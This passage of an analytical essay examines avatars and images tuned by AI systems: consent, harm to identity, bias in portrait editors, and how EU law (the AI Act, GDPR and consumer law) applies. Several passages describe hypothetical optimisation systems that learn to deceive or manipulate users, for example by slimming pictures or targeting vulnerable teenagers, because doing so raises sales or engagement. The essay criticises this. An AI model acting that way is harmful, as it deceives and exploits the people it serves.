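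The word "personalisation" is even less accurate for experiments, where users get a variant only because the system needs data on it. These users are test subjects, and any benefit goes mostly to the company and to later users. This differs from a website testing button colours on its visitors, which few people mind, because an avatar is a picture of the user.

People can agree to experiments without knowing all the details. Patients in drug trials agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, but they know that they are in a trial, what it is for and when it will end. Users of the fitness app could agree on similar terms to try bodies that the app doesn't point out to them. This is acceptable because they consent to being in an experiment. A general agreement to personalisation isn't enough, because it doesn't tell them that they are in one.

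Rules built around personal data can also miss influence altogether, because influencing people doesn't require identifying them. The University of Barcelona's ethics commission decided that the study of the panel with swapped avatars needed no approval because the survey collected no demographic or identifying data and amounted to feedback on the panel. That may be sensible for a harmless trick on a conference audience, but a company could make the same argument about an anonymous test of a million avatars.

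An operator should also ask for consent before the user puts on the avatar. In the 2007 height experiment, students with short avatars were the most likely to accept a bad deal. If that result is right, an avatar could make people more willing to agree to a consent form shown inside VR, and medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid.

None of this makes the pay talk acceptable. An employee who wants to stay on good terms with her employer may not feel free to refuse, and even if she agreed, she couldn't consent on behalf of the manager, whose judgement the software also distorts. If the employer told them both, it would no longer be acting in secret, but it would still be making its staff look smaller before discussing their pay. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right. Whether or not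 that holds in general, it fits this case well, since the employee would still have a complaint about unfair treatment after full disclosure.

### Does telling people spoil the effect?

Operators might object that an avatar stops working once people know what it is for. Theories of the Proteus effect give conflicting predictions about this. If users infer from their avatar's height that they are confident, learning that a company chose that height to make them feel confident should undercut the inference. If the avatar works by bringing ideas to mind, knowing its purpose may make little difference.

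Some reactions in VR persist even when people know that what they see isn't real. In a 2002 experiment that Madary and Metzinger describe, people stood at the edge of a deep virtual pit. Their heart rates rose and their skin showed signs of stress, although they knew they were in no danger. Fisher suggests in *Emotion and Ethics in Virtual Reality* that this happens because people can react to what seems to be happening to their avatar before they become consciously aware that it isn't physically happening. For example, a virtual monster may cause a jolt of fear that fades as they realise it can't hurt them.

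This is only part of what an operator would want to know. Participants in avatar experiments also know that their bodies are virtual, and this evidently doesn't prevent the effect. Knowing that someone chose the body to change your behaviour is different, and it might make you resist. Earlier work on mimicry found that people trust a virtual agent less if they notice it copying them. But participants in the week-long study of exercise videos had every reason to suspect what the videos were for, and their crunches still improved more than the control group's. Because the study had no group that was unaware of the videos' purpose, it can't show whether knowing helped, hurt or made no difference.

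A direct test would need four groups, with two different avatars and with or without an explanation of their purpose. It would also have to be large. Suppose that the effect is d = 0.37 when people don't know the purpose and half that when they do. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those effects, the experiment needs

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.37 − 0.185)² ≈ 920

people in each group, or nearly 3,700 altogether. If disclosure removed the effect completely, about 920 people in total would be enough. A study with 80 participants that found no difference would tell us almost nothing.

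An operator with a million users could easily run this test, but neither result would justify keeping the purpose secret. If the effect persists after disclosure, the operator loses nothing by being open. If it doesn't, the avatar was working only because people didn't know what was going on, which Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, considers sufficient for manipulation. The operator could still argue that the benefit justifies the manipulation, as in the case of the abusive partner, but it could no longer deny manipulating people.

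The result would matter more to users. If tuning still affects users who have been told about it, disclosure doesn't protect them, just as the marketing expert's knowledge didn't protect her from the baby advertisements. Users would also need a way to turn the tuning off.

### Taking consent back

The app can easily stop adjusting the avatar and go back to the first version, or to one the user picks. But that doesn't undo how she has come to see herself in the meantime. An operator can't honestly promise that this change will fade, because few studies have looked for lasting effects.

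Tuning an avatar may also affect whether the user wants to withdraw consent. A man might use a slightly slimmed avatar every day for a year before the company tells him about the slimming and offers him an accurate one. If the accurate one makes him feel fat and he asks for the slim one back, his choice is informed, but the tuning may have created the preference behind it. His choice is therefore weak evidence that he would have agreed at the start. It still carries some weight, because people's tastes change for many reasons and few would hold them forever to what they wanted a year ago.

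Asking for consent early and repeatedly would help. Before any tuning begins, the operator could record what the user wants and which changes he would not accept. Every few months, it could return him to the original avatar for a week and then ask whether he wants to carry on. A yes after a week away is better evidence than a yes given while he is looking at the slim version. A dated history of every change would let him see how far the avatar had drifted, which is hard to notice when each change is only a millimetre.

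People may also need help when they stop using a tuned avatar. Researchers who run VR experiments are already advised to help participants readjust to the real world when they take off the headset. A clinic that has spent months changing how a patient sees her body would have to plan for this more carefully, perhaps by reversing the changes in stages. Experiments would need to test whether a gradual return works better than a sudden one.

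### Children and patients

Children are poorly equipped to give this kind of consent, and parents who give it for them can't easily tell what they are agreeing to. A mother who looks over her son's shoulder at a cartoon knight doesn't notice that it is taller than last week's, or that he plays longer because of it.

On Klenk's account, parents often influence small children without giving reasons, because the children wouldn't understand them yet. This is usually fine. A games company can't claim the same permission just because its players are young. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong because it violates the terms of a relationship. Parents are supposed to act for their child's good and have to live with the results, whereas the company wants the child to keep playing.

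Teenagers understand more, but an operator may be able to tell when they are vulnerable. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", information that advertisers could use to target them. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the tools were for targeting ads. Susser and colleagues think the practice, if it happened, was undoubtedly manipulative. A headset records how someone moves and stands, so a tuning system might learn to change a teenager's avatar when they felt worst about their body. No one would have to design it to do this if changes at those moments increased sales the most.

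Patients can usually consent for themselves, but illness puts pressure on them. Madary and Metzinger warn of the therapeutic misconception, in which patients overrate an experimental treatment, perhaps just because it is new. A doctor who has known a patient for years may be better able to judge whether the patient understands the research or is acting out of desperation. But a patient might also accept a new virtual body to avoid upsetting the doctor. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug for that reason, and they class this sort of pressure as manipulation.

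Some patients also face risks that most users don't. Madary and Metzinger are particularly concerned about people prone to depersonalisation, a condition in which a person feels detached from themselves, because long sessions in another body might make it worse. Consent can't protect a patient who doesn't know she is vulnerable, so someone has to screen her first. A clinic can do that with existing questionnaires, but a consumer app that offers the same body to anyone who downloads it generally has no clinician to ask the questions or act on the answers.

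Clinics may have good reasons to change a patient's avatar without announcing each change. A therapist treating distorted body image might want to know which of several bodies a patient takes for her own, and telling her the answer beforehand would make the exercise pointless. The patient can agree in advance not to be told, as people in drug trials do, and the therapist can tell her the answer afterward.

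## What harm can a designed body do to a person's identity?

A user can know exactly why an operator gave her a particular avatar, agree to it freely and still come away thinking worse of herself. Identity harm is damage to how people see themselves, to their control over how they are shown, or to their standing as the author of what they do. A designed body might make its user dislike her own body, show her as someone she isn't, persist as a copy she can't withdraw, or say things she later mistakes for her own words. Researchers have run experiments on body image and audited image software for misrepresentation, but the worries about copies and authorship still rest mostly on argument.

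### Sexualised and slimmed bodies

*The embodiment of sexualized virtual selves* (Fox, Bailenson and Tricase, 2012) tested whether a sexualised avatar leads a woman to see herself as something for others to look at, which psychologists call self-objectification. In VR, 42 women had a voluptuous body in tight, revealing clothes, and 44 had a less curvy body in conservative ones. Some avatars in each group had the woman's own face, modelled from photographs taken about six weeks earlier for what seemed to be an unrelated study. The others had a stranger's face. Each woman moved in front of a virtual mirror and then had a scripted conversation with a man's avatar. Afterwards she wrote down whatever was on her mind, and two coders who didn't know which avatar she had used counted the thoughts about her body.

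Women with sexualised avatars had 0.86 thoughts about their bodies on average, compared with 0.27 for the others (d of about 0.6). It made no significant difference whose face the avatar had. This is experimental evidence that a virtual body can draw its user's attention to her looks, at least for a few minutes. But these thoughts needn't be unhappy, and the paper reports no measure of shame or dissatisfaction. Fox and colleagues also acknowledge that meeting a man straight after the mirror may have contributed to the effect.

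Their more alarming claim, that having certain avatars led women to blame rape victims, has little support in their data. They had predicted that sexualised avatars would increase agreement with false beliefs about rape, such as that most victims are promiscuous, but found no overall difference. Among women with sexualised avatars, those who saw their own face agreed more than those who saw a stranger's (1.95 compared with 1.54 on a five-point scale). But women who saw their own face on a conservatively dressed body averaged 1.82, which was not significantly different from 1.95. All three averages are well on the disagreement side of the scale.

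Most recent research on altered self-images concerns filters, which change a user's face or body in a photo or live video. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) found eight studies of AI-enhanced self-images published since 2021 that met its criteria, and it classes only one as a randomised experiment. In that experiment, 187 American adults either used a slimming filter on their own image, watched a stranger use one, or used a plain colour filter on their own image. People who used the slimming filter compared themselves with their slimmed image more than those who watched compared themselves with the stranger. They were also more likely to prefer the filtered image to their real appearance.

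The experiment also linked slimming filters to a stronger wish to lose weight, but only through these comparisons and obsessive worries about appearance. The researchers could assign people to a filter but couldn't control how much they worried. People who were already anxious about their weight may have both worried more and had a stronger wish to lose weight.

The surveys in the review are correlational. Among 780 users of AI beauty filters in India, those who used them more had a worse body image and more fear that others would judge their looks. The filters may have contributed to this, but people who dislike their appearance also have more reason to use a filter. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, which followed people over time, reports evidence for both directions. Anxiety predicted later attempts to manage one's appearance, and those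 attempts predicted later anxiety.

People also keep using filters partly because they would lose a benefit by stopping. In *What is beautiful is still good*, a beauty filter raised other people's ratings of a face by a median of one point on a seven-point scale and lowered no one's score.

Soman and colleagues conclude that the harm seems concentrated in idealised images. In a survey of 536 filter users, those who wanted to look ideal were less accepting of themselves, while those who wanted to look like themselves, or like something else entirely, were more accepting. The pattern is plausible, but everyone surveyed used filters, so the survey doesn't show that people who want to look ideal would be better off without them.

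It is also too early to call faithful copies safe. Soman and colleagues base that claim partly on an augmented reality experiment by Fiedler and colleagues. The experiment recorded self-esteem and worries about body shape as possible influences on how people judged a virtual human's weight, so it did not test whether seeing the virtual human changed either of them. Digital Wellness Lab's *Young People's Use of Avatars and Virtual Character Customization* describes a study in which adults saw virtual versions of their own bodies. The women were more dissatisfied afterwards than the men, and often said they looked larger or shorter than they liked.

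*The Virtual You*, a University of Bristol review (Javornik, Godwin and colleagues, 2025), draws on published research and three workshops with academics, companies and students. It concludes that an idealised self-image online "typically worsens" mental well-being, while an authentic one is associated with greater self-acceptance. "Worsens" implies causation, but the evidence is largely correlational, and the review also mentions research in which aspirational images increased confidence. Javornik and colleagues write that much less is known about avatars than about social media and filters, and they assume that the effects of avatars are similarly mixed.

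### Teenagers

Javornik and colleagues report that 80% of girls have used a filter or retouching app on their photos by age 13. The figure comes from Unilever, which sells beauty products, so it may not be exact, but many children see improved versions of themselves before they have finished growing.

Few experiments have studied this age group, and their results conflict. The Digital Wellness Lab, a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, describes one in which both girls and boys self-objectified more after playing a game as a sexualised character. But *Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification*, a meta-analysis, mentions another in which sexualised pictures had no effect on girls. Results for adults are more consistent, as the same meta-analysis lists several experiments in which sexualised images or game avatars increased self-objectification among young women. *Female Gaming,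 Gaming Addiction, and the Role of Women Within Gaming Culture* also links playing as sexualised female characters with greater acceptance of rape myths among adolescents, which is closer to what Fox and colleagues predicted than to what they found.

Other evidence on teenagers is correlational. Young people who score higher on measures of problematic gaming tend to identify more with their avatars, or to idealise them. Identifying intensely with an avatar might keep them playing, or unhappy teenagers might both play too much and prefer being someone else. The link seems to be weaker among those who play to socialise than among those who play to escape.

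In a study of the online game RuneScape, some girls resented that the clothes for female characters were much more revealing and less practical than those for male ones. They also admitted that they enjoyed playing an attractive character.

### Portraits that drift

Image software can misrepresent people without anyone planning it. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked three AI image editors to edit 84 portraits to show each person as, for example, a chief executive, a cleaner or someone 30 years older. The portraits covered seven racial groups, both sexes and six age bands, and none of the 20 instructions mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

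Based on scores from two AI models for the 5,040 results, each editor lightened the person's skin in 62–71% of its pictures. The rate was 72–75% for pictures of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The scores also indicated that the person's apparent race changed in 14% of pictures of Indian people, but only 1% of those of White people.

The reported overall rate of lightening may well be too high. Seo and colleagues had people rate 500 of the same pictures on a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher scores mean lighter skin. The AI models' average ratings for the three editors ranged from 3.46 to 3.64, while the human averages ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, so people saw only a little over a third as much lightening. But the human raters also found significant differences in how the editors changed the skin tone of different racial groups.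 This unequal treatment is therefore better established than the percentages, although the evidence comes from only 12 portraits per group.

Seo and colleagues then tried adding a description of the person's skin, hair and features to the instruction. They report that this reduced racial change by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people, on a scale from 1 to 5. These figures don't fit with the rest of the paper. The reported reductions average 0.87 across seven groups of equal size, but the editor they tested started with an average score of 1.62, which could fall by at most 0.62 before reaching the minimum of 1. Either the sample contained unusually bad cases or there is an error. Even if the method works, some users have to describe their own faces in detail to get what others get automatically, as Seo and colleagues point out.

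The editors also followed gender stereotypes. In a separate test with 50 occupations, two editors shifted their pictures towards the sex that people associate with the job 84% and 86% of the time. The researchers gave the editors a man's and a woman's picture together, so these percentages don't measure how often a single user's gender would change. Editors could also leave out a disability. When asked to show a person as a wheelchair user, one editor returned a portrait with no visible change.

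Commercial editors also change faces in ways nobody requested. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) had five current editors preview jaw or nose surgery on computer-generated faces, with instructions not to smooth skin or apply a beauty filter. The most common failure, according to Ilyosbekov, was still general beautification, with smoother skin, whiter teeth and slightly larger eyes. Colours outside the area to be edited changed about half as much as colours inside it (medians of 3.14 and 6.6). That measure counts any colour change, so it doesn't show how much of the change was flattering.

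Ilyosbekov also found a simple remedy. Cutting out the edited region and pasting it back onto the original photo reduced the unwanted change to 0.04. The test used only eight invented people, but the method needs no access to the AI model's internals, so an operator whose edits accidentally whiten users' teeth could probably prevent this.

These audits show that the software misrepresents people, but not how this affects them. Neither measured how people felt about receiving a lighter or prettier version of themselves, or whether editors make people slimmer or more sexualised. Both tested flat pictures rather than avatars. If similar models generate avatars, the bias could carry over to tuning, because a system can only choose among the variants it has. For example, if it produces 20 candidates for an Indian man and 15 are paler than he is, it may well settle on a paler one even if skin tone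 has no effect on the objective.

People make such omissions too. Ramirez, Clark and colleagues mention in *Embodiment, Relationships, and Sexuality* (2025) that Meta at first gave avatars in its virtual world Horizon Worlds no legs, which limited how people with mobility-related disabilities could show themselves. An academic in one of the Bristol workshops argued that people who can't find their body shape or skin texture in a menu get the subtle message that their body isn't acceptable. This worry is reasonable, but nobody in the workshop had tested it.

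### Copies that outlast consent

Thommy Eriksson, who studies virtual reality at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, uses the term "virtual clone" for a replica of someone's looks and behaviour that can get out of that person's control. Eriksson says in *Virtual Clones & the Right to Your Identity*, an interview with Bye, that a clone can also outlast the person it copies. Film-makers have used replicas of dead actors, and Eriksson recalls that parents in South Korea met a virtual replica of their child.

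Eriksson and the technology ethicist Mathana ask what would happen if anyone could do anything to anyone virtually. In 2022 Eriksson thought this might be possible in 10 or 20 years. Parts of it arrived sooner, and by 2026 CyberSelf could produce a talking double of its user, although with the user's consent.

Withdrawing consent may not undo the copying. Suppose a saleswoman lets her employer make a double of her to greet customers, then leaves because she thinks the company cheats its customers. The employer can stop using the double, but it can't retrieve the recordings customers have saved, and it may have trained other software on her voice. If the employer keeps using the double, people will still hear her voice recommending products she now warns her friends about.

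Ramirez and colleagues argue that interfering with someone's virtual body could harm more than their property. They draw on the philosopher Sean Aas, who asks whether breaking a person's prosthetic limb is closer to property damage or to assault. Aas thinks an artificial object counts as part of the body if it gives our minds "a toehold in the world", if we feel profoundly attached to it and violated when someone invades it, and if we rely on it to do what we want. Ramirez and colleagues argue that virtual bodies could meet all three conditions once people live much of their lives in virtual spaces. In *Digital Dignity and the Expansion of Selves*, Ramirez concludes that respect for human dignity requires protecting digital bodies as well as physical ones.

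Few people depend on a virtual body that much, so the argument covers only a small group for now. For them, it is a good argument against secret tuning, which would be more like altering someone's prosthetic hand while they slept than like updating an app. But it fits the saleswoman's case poorly, because she doesn't rely on her double to carry out her wishes. She objects to it doing what her old employer wants.

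The other theory that Ramirez and colleagues use explains her case better. According to narrative theories, who a person is depends on the story of her life, which she tells and other people help to write. If her double keeps talking, it adds episodes to other people's version of the story that never happened in hers. This plausibly harms her, but the claim so far rests on argument, and no study has followed people whose doubles kept working after they objected.

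There is a little evidence on losing an avatar altogether. Digital Wellness Lab reports interviews with children who had been locked out of games, or who had lost items they had collected for their avatars as punishment for breaking rules. The children found this hurtful and sometimes out of proportion to what they had done. Part of the loss was financial, so it's hard to tell how much of the hurt was about identity.

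### Not knowing which words were yours

The experiments on speaking avatars and edited videos suggest that an avatar that speaks for its user, as ProxyMe's does, can leave her unsure what she herself said. Nobody has yet measured whether this confusion harms anyone.

Narrative theory suggests why a designed body might harm a person's identity. The philosopher Marya Schechtman, whom Ramirez and colleagues discuss, thinks people's life stories must fit the basic facts of the world, and that they must be able to explain the relevant parts when needed. Suppose a manager's avatar softens her criticism of an employee as she speaks. She remembers giving him a clear warning, but he remembers being praised. When she dismisses him a month later, she can't accurately describe what she told him, though she was there and believes she is being honest.

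People can also mistakenly credit or blame the software for what a person did. A man who insulted a colleague could blame the software, and if it sometimes rewrites what he says, the colleague can't prove him wrong. A shy woman whose avatar makes her sound confident might get a job and still doubt that she earned it, and she would have lost a chance to find out what she could do on her own.

The danger to a speaker's identity comes from changes to her words that she doesn't know about, or that are so small and frequent that she stops keeping track of them. A translation tool that always made its user a little more polite might make such changes without anyone objecting. By contrast, a politician who uses a speechwriter knows that someone else wrote the speech, and can read it beforehand and cross out a line. Politicians have long worked this way, and few people think it damages their identity.

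### What people gain from another body

The freedom to design avatars can help people find the right body, even though it also lets an operator give them the wrong one. Ramirez and colleagues quote two social VR users whom Guo Freeman and others interviewed. Both felt more comfortable in feminine avatars than in their physical bodies. One said the experience gave them the confidence to begin gender-affirming treatment, and the other called it evidence about which direction to take their body outside VR.

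Studies of younger people have found similar results. Digital Wellness Lab describes transgender and gender-diverse adolescents who made avatars of the gender they identified with. They appreciated that other players and characters used their chosen names and pronouns without question. Some wanted games to stop forcing them to choose between male and female at the start. Limited evidence also suggests that having such an avatar in VR can reduce gender dysphoria, the distress people feel when their body or social role doesn't match their gender.

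Most of this evidence comes from interviews with people who chose their avatars and liked them. In the VR experiment *Am I Still Me?*, which assigned every participant an avatar of the opposite gender, most said it had not changed their behaviour or their sense of gender. These results are compatible, because the experience can matter much more to someone who is questioning their gender than to someone who isn't. They also suggest that much of the benefit depends on controlling the avatar. An editor that changes a nurse avatar into a woman because most nurses are women would take away the control these adolescents valued.

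An avatar can also hide features that invite prejudice or scrutiny. Some women who play games avoid voice chat so that other players won't know their sex and harass them. Soman and colleagues describe a study in which people worked together using cartoon-like avatars they had assembled themselves. Compared with ordinary video, the avatars increased self-esteem (d = 1.05) and satisfaction with the collaboration (d = 0.74). Effects that large should be replicated before anyone relies on them, but it makes sense that people feel better when they aren't looking at their own face throughout a meeting.

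Hiding a trait has a drawback, because it doesn't reduce prejudice against that trait. If every wheelchair user in a company had a standing avatar, colleagues would never learn to work with someone in a wheelchair, and a person who wanted to be seen in one might feel pressure to stand too. So whether the avatar helps depends on who decided to leave the wheelchair out.

Another possible objection is that hiding a trait deceives others. The philosopher A. Lloyd argues that people must tell a potential sexual partner anything that would be a "dealbreaker" for them, even that their long blonde hair is a wig. Ramirez and colleagues reply that this rule would require a transgender woman to deny that she is a woman to anyone who holds that view, and would make similar demands on people who identify with a virtual body. Their reply is strong for people whose body expresses who they are, but less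 convincing for a man who doesn't identify with his digitally widened shoulders and only uses them to get more dates. The objection is weaker in a work meeting than in dating, since colleagues are rarely entitled to know what someone's legs look like.

The most ambitious claims of benefit concern therapy. *Virtual reality and embodiment* (2026), a short review, cites studies in which virtual bodies reduced depression and increased self-compassion, and others in which VR relieved pain or social anxiety. It attributes all of these effects to embodiment, which seems too broad. VR can relieve pain by distracting patients, and it treats a fear of public speaking by giving them an audience to practise on. Neither requires a different body. The review also acknowledges that many studies are small, use inconsistent methods and measure only immediate effects.

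Avatars can help or harm a person's body image. Digital Wellness Lab describes a case study in which repeated sessions with a virtual version of the patient's own body helped reduce symptoms of anorexia. In another study, researchers showed avatars of different weights to adolescent girls with anorexia and tracked their head movements to see where they looked. The girls paid most attention to the underweight avatars. A system that treated attention as a sign of success would have shown them more underweight avatars.

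These benefits and harms are hard to compare because researchers have studied them in different ways. Much of the evidence for benefits comes from people who picked their own avatars or went to a clinic for help, while the clearest evidence for harm comes from experiments in which researchers assigned people a sexualised body or a slimming filter. Part of the difference in outcomes may therefore be due to choice rather than the bodies themselves. An experiment could separate the two by letting some people choose an idealised avatar, assigning the same one to others, and measuring how both groups felt about their bodies a month later.

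Ramirez and colleagues describe some virtual bodies as transformative, meaning that even people who choose them can't fully understand the effects beforehand, just as nobody can fully understand what becoming a parent will do to them. The people Freeman interviewed were glad to have learned something so important about their gender, but they could not have given fully informed consent to learning it. Ramirez and colleagues conclude that virtual bodies can be a genuine part of the self, and that ideas about identity, relationships and consent should change accordingly. They also think that anyone who puts people in bodies they might object to, without asking them, needs an especially good justification. A man who tries a female avatar for an evening can stop when he loses interest. If a system changed his avatar's sex overnight to see whether he would stay online longer, he would have to realize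 he was in an experiment before he could choose to leave it.

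## What does the law already forbid?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulative avatars. It prohibits AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions. The ban took effect in February 2025, but enforcement was due to begin only on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the tuning described so far would probably fall outside the ban because it wouldn't harm any one person enough, but ordinary consumer law covers more of it.

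The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the fullest account of how Article 5 works in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the highest fines in the Act.

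### The ban on manipulation, applied to a shop

Take the online clothes shop that shows customers pictures of themselves in its jackets without their having asked. Suppose an AI system makes the pictures and keeps using whichever ones sell. To show that the shop broke Article 5(1)(a), an authority would have to establish four things:

- the system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique;
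- the technique materially distorted customers' behaviour, or had that objective;
- it did so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision";
- the resulting decisions caused significant harm, or were reasonably likely to.

The Commission first proposed banning only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The addition matters for the shop because its customers can see the pictures. The guidelines define subliminal techniques broadly enough to include influences whose workings people don't notice, and customers may not know that seeing themselves in a brand can make them like it more. But that reading would also cover much ordinary advertising, which the Commission doesn't regard as manipulative in itself.

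If the system also makes customers look slimmer, the technique is much easier to prove, because the picture gives them false information about how the jacket would look. The Commission counts misleading information as deceptive if its purpose or effect is to distort people's behaviour. The shop couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody had told the software to slim anyone. The ban also covers systems that learn to manipulate or deceive on their own, for example because doing so improves their performance. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation, provided the company has taken suitable precautions against serious harm. It would be hard to call the slimming incidental if the system kept doing it because it raised sales.

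Recital 29 of the Act, which explains the law's purpose but creates no duties of its own, warns that virtual reality could make manipulation easier by giving more control over what people perceive. The Commission repeats the warning in its guidelines, but its example is a game whose headgear reads players' brain activity and secretly extracts information such as bank details. All the conditions for the ban still apply when a headset is used, though its use could help an authority argue that users were unaware of an influence.

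Distorted behaviour is harder to prove than the technique, because the Commission excludes "minor" influences. In the earlier virtual shop example, a small change brought in about 9,000 extra buyers per million users. An authority could argue that those people made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, which is what the law describes. The shop could reply that an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is very minor. The authority wouldn't have to identify those buyers, since the Commission thinks it is enough that a technique is likely to distort the behaviour of an average person in the targeted group. When a system personalises its influence, an authority can also consider its effect on particular individuals.

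The Commission sets a high standard for an informed decision, which requires people to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. By that standard, customers who don't know why the shop picked their pictures lack relevant information. But the ban applies only if their ability to decide is substantially reduced, and someone who can see the price, the fabric and an accurate picture can still judge a jacket fairly well. Telling customers about the tuning would further weaken the case that the ban applies. For example, the Commission doesn't consider a language course that uses subliminal techniques manipulative if users know about the techniques and freely consent.

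Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. If a jacket costs €100, the shop takes an extra €900,000 from its 9,000 additional buyers. The European Commission considers the number of people affected relevant, but it also requires the effect on each individual to be significant, so an authority can't just add up many small losses. No customer has spent more than €100, each received a jacket, and EU law generally lets people return online purchases within 14 days. The Commission is less likely to regard short-lived, reversible effects as significant. The shop would therefore probably not be breaking Article 5, even if an authority could prove everything else.

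A customer might have a stronger complaint if months of slimmed pictures had made her ill. The Commission recognises psychological harm, and notes that it can build up slowly and be hard to measure. The authority would have to show that the shop's pictures, rather than other things in her life, caused her illness, and that the shop could reasonably have foreseen it. The experiments on slimming filters would lend the authority's case some support, but they measured how people compared and judged their appearance, not whether anyone became ill.

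Other tuned avatars could do more obvious damage. The guidelines give the example of a wellness chatbot that pushes people into excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban would apply if a user could be expected to suffer something like a heart attack, even if the company never intended it. A fitness avatar that kept someone running on an injured knee would be a similar case. An employee who accepted €1,000 a year less because software had made her look shorter would lose €10,000 over a decade, which is much easier to call significant than the price of a jacket.

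### Children, patients and research

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority still has to prove distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that people in these groups may already find such decisions harder.

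One of its examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively. It lists body dissatisfaction and eating disorders among the harms to young users of addictive services. It also recommends caution where the risk is uncertain, because a risk acceptable for adults may not be acceptable for children. So an authority would have a much better case against a game that slimmed a girl's avatar whenever this kept her playing than against the clothes shop.

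Many vulnerable adults fall outside this second ban. The Commission specifically excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. Exploiting a lonely person may still break the general ban on manipulation, though. Disliking your body presumably doesn't qualify either. A long-term eating disorder might count as a disability, because the Commission's definition includes lasting mental impairments.

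Clinics have more freedom, because the European Commission accepts that psychological treatment may use AI-enabled subliminal techniques if the clinic follows medical standards and the law and gets explicit consent. A therapist could therefore probably adjust a patient's avatar without announcing each change, as long as the patient had agreed to this.

Universities can also study tuning, because the Act exempts AI systems made and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts companies' development work before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that tested 20 avatars on its paying customers couldn't avoid the ban by calling this research.

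### What a label would tell the user

Since August 2026 the AI Act has also required companies to identify synthetic media. Xinhua reports that AI-generated or altered images, video and audio must carry clear labels and machine-readable marks, and that chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI. Companies that supply AI systems must make the output detectable by software, while those that use them must disclose deepfakes, which are fakes of people, places or events that viewers could take for genuine.

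The shop's pictures may not be deepfakes when only the customer sees them. She knows she has never worn the jacket, so she is unlikely to mistake the picture for a real photograph, though a stranger might. A cartoon avatar in a game is even further from the definition, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph of the player.

Even with a perfect "Made with AI" label, a shopper would learn only how the shop produced the picture of her. She wouldn't learn what she most needs to know, which is that the shop tested several versions of her body and picked the one most likely to sell her a jacket.

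The duty to disclose emotion recognition might be more useful. Under the AI Act, an emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or movements, and companies that use one generally have to tell the people exposed to it. A company whose headset game detected boredom in a player's posture and changed her avatar in response would probably have to tell her. But a tuning system doesn't need to infer what anyone feels. It could learn that players who stand a certain way usually log off soon afterwards, and that a taller avatar keeps them playing longer. The company could argue that the Act's definition doesn't cover this system because it only predicts behaviour, but a regulator could respond that being about to log off is an intention.

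The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that used a headset to detect an employee's anxiety during a pay negotiation would break this rule, and an authority wouldn't have to show that she had lost money. If the software made her avatar shorter without inferring her emotions, the authority would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation and prove significant harm. The Act also sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, including some that employers use, but Xinhua reports that the EU has postponed rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027.

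### Faces, movements and profiles

Most of the data a system would use to tune an avatar is personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects. The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data, but only when a company processes it to identify a particular person. A face scan used to unlock a headset gets this extra protection, but the same scan may not if it is used only to shape an avatar's face. The motion-recognition model in *Am I Still Me?* could usually identify people by their movements, even when their avatar had a stranger's body, but movement data gets the extra protection only if the company processes it for that purpose.

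Tuning one person's avatar would almost certainly count as profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German agency SCHUFA's credit scoring was profiling. According to the guidelines, the agency placed each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumed they would behave as that group had. A system that pools data from many users to predict how one of them will respond to a taller avatar relies on the same assumption.

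Profiling is legal, but the company needs a lawful basis and has to be open about it. In another 2023 case, the court found that Meta needed consent to personalise advertisements using data about what people did outside its own service. People can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company then has to stop. The shop's customers could therefore end the jacket pictures without proving that the pictures affected them. The GDPR's stricter limits on fully automated decisions would help them less, because those limits cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan.

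A games company could make every avatar three centimetres taller without profiling anybody, once its tests had shown that the extra height had the intended effect.

### Consumer law and the planned Digital Fairness Act

The most important law for the clothes shop is an older one, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they otherwise wouldn't. It doesn't require significant harm, or proof that anyone's behaviour changed.

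Secretly slimmed pictures would be a good target for this directive, because they mislead customers about the product. Accurate pictures would be harder to challenge, but the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's choices. In 2024 it accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. An authority would still need evidence that the pictures were likely to change what customers bought, and the experiments on self-endorsing measured only liking and intentions.

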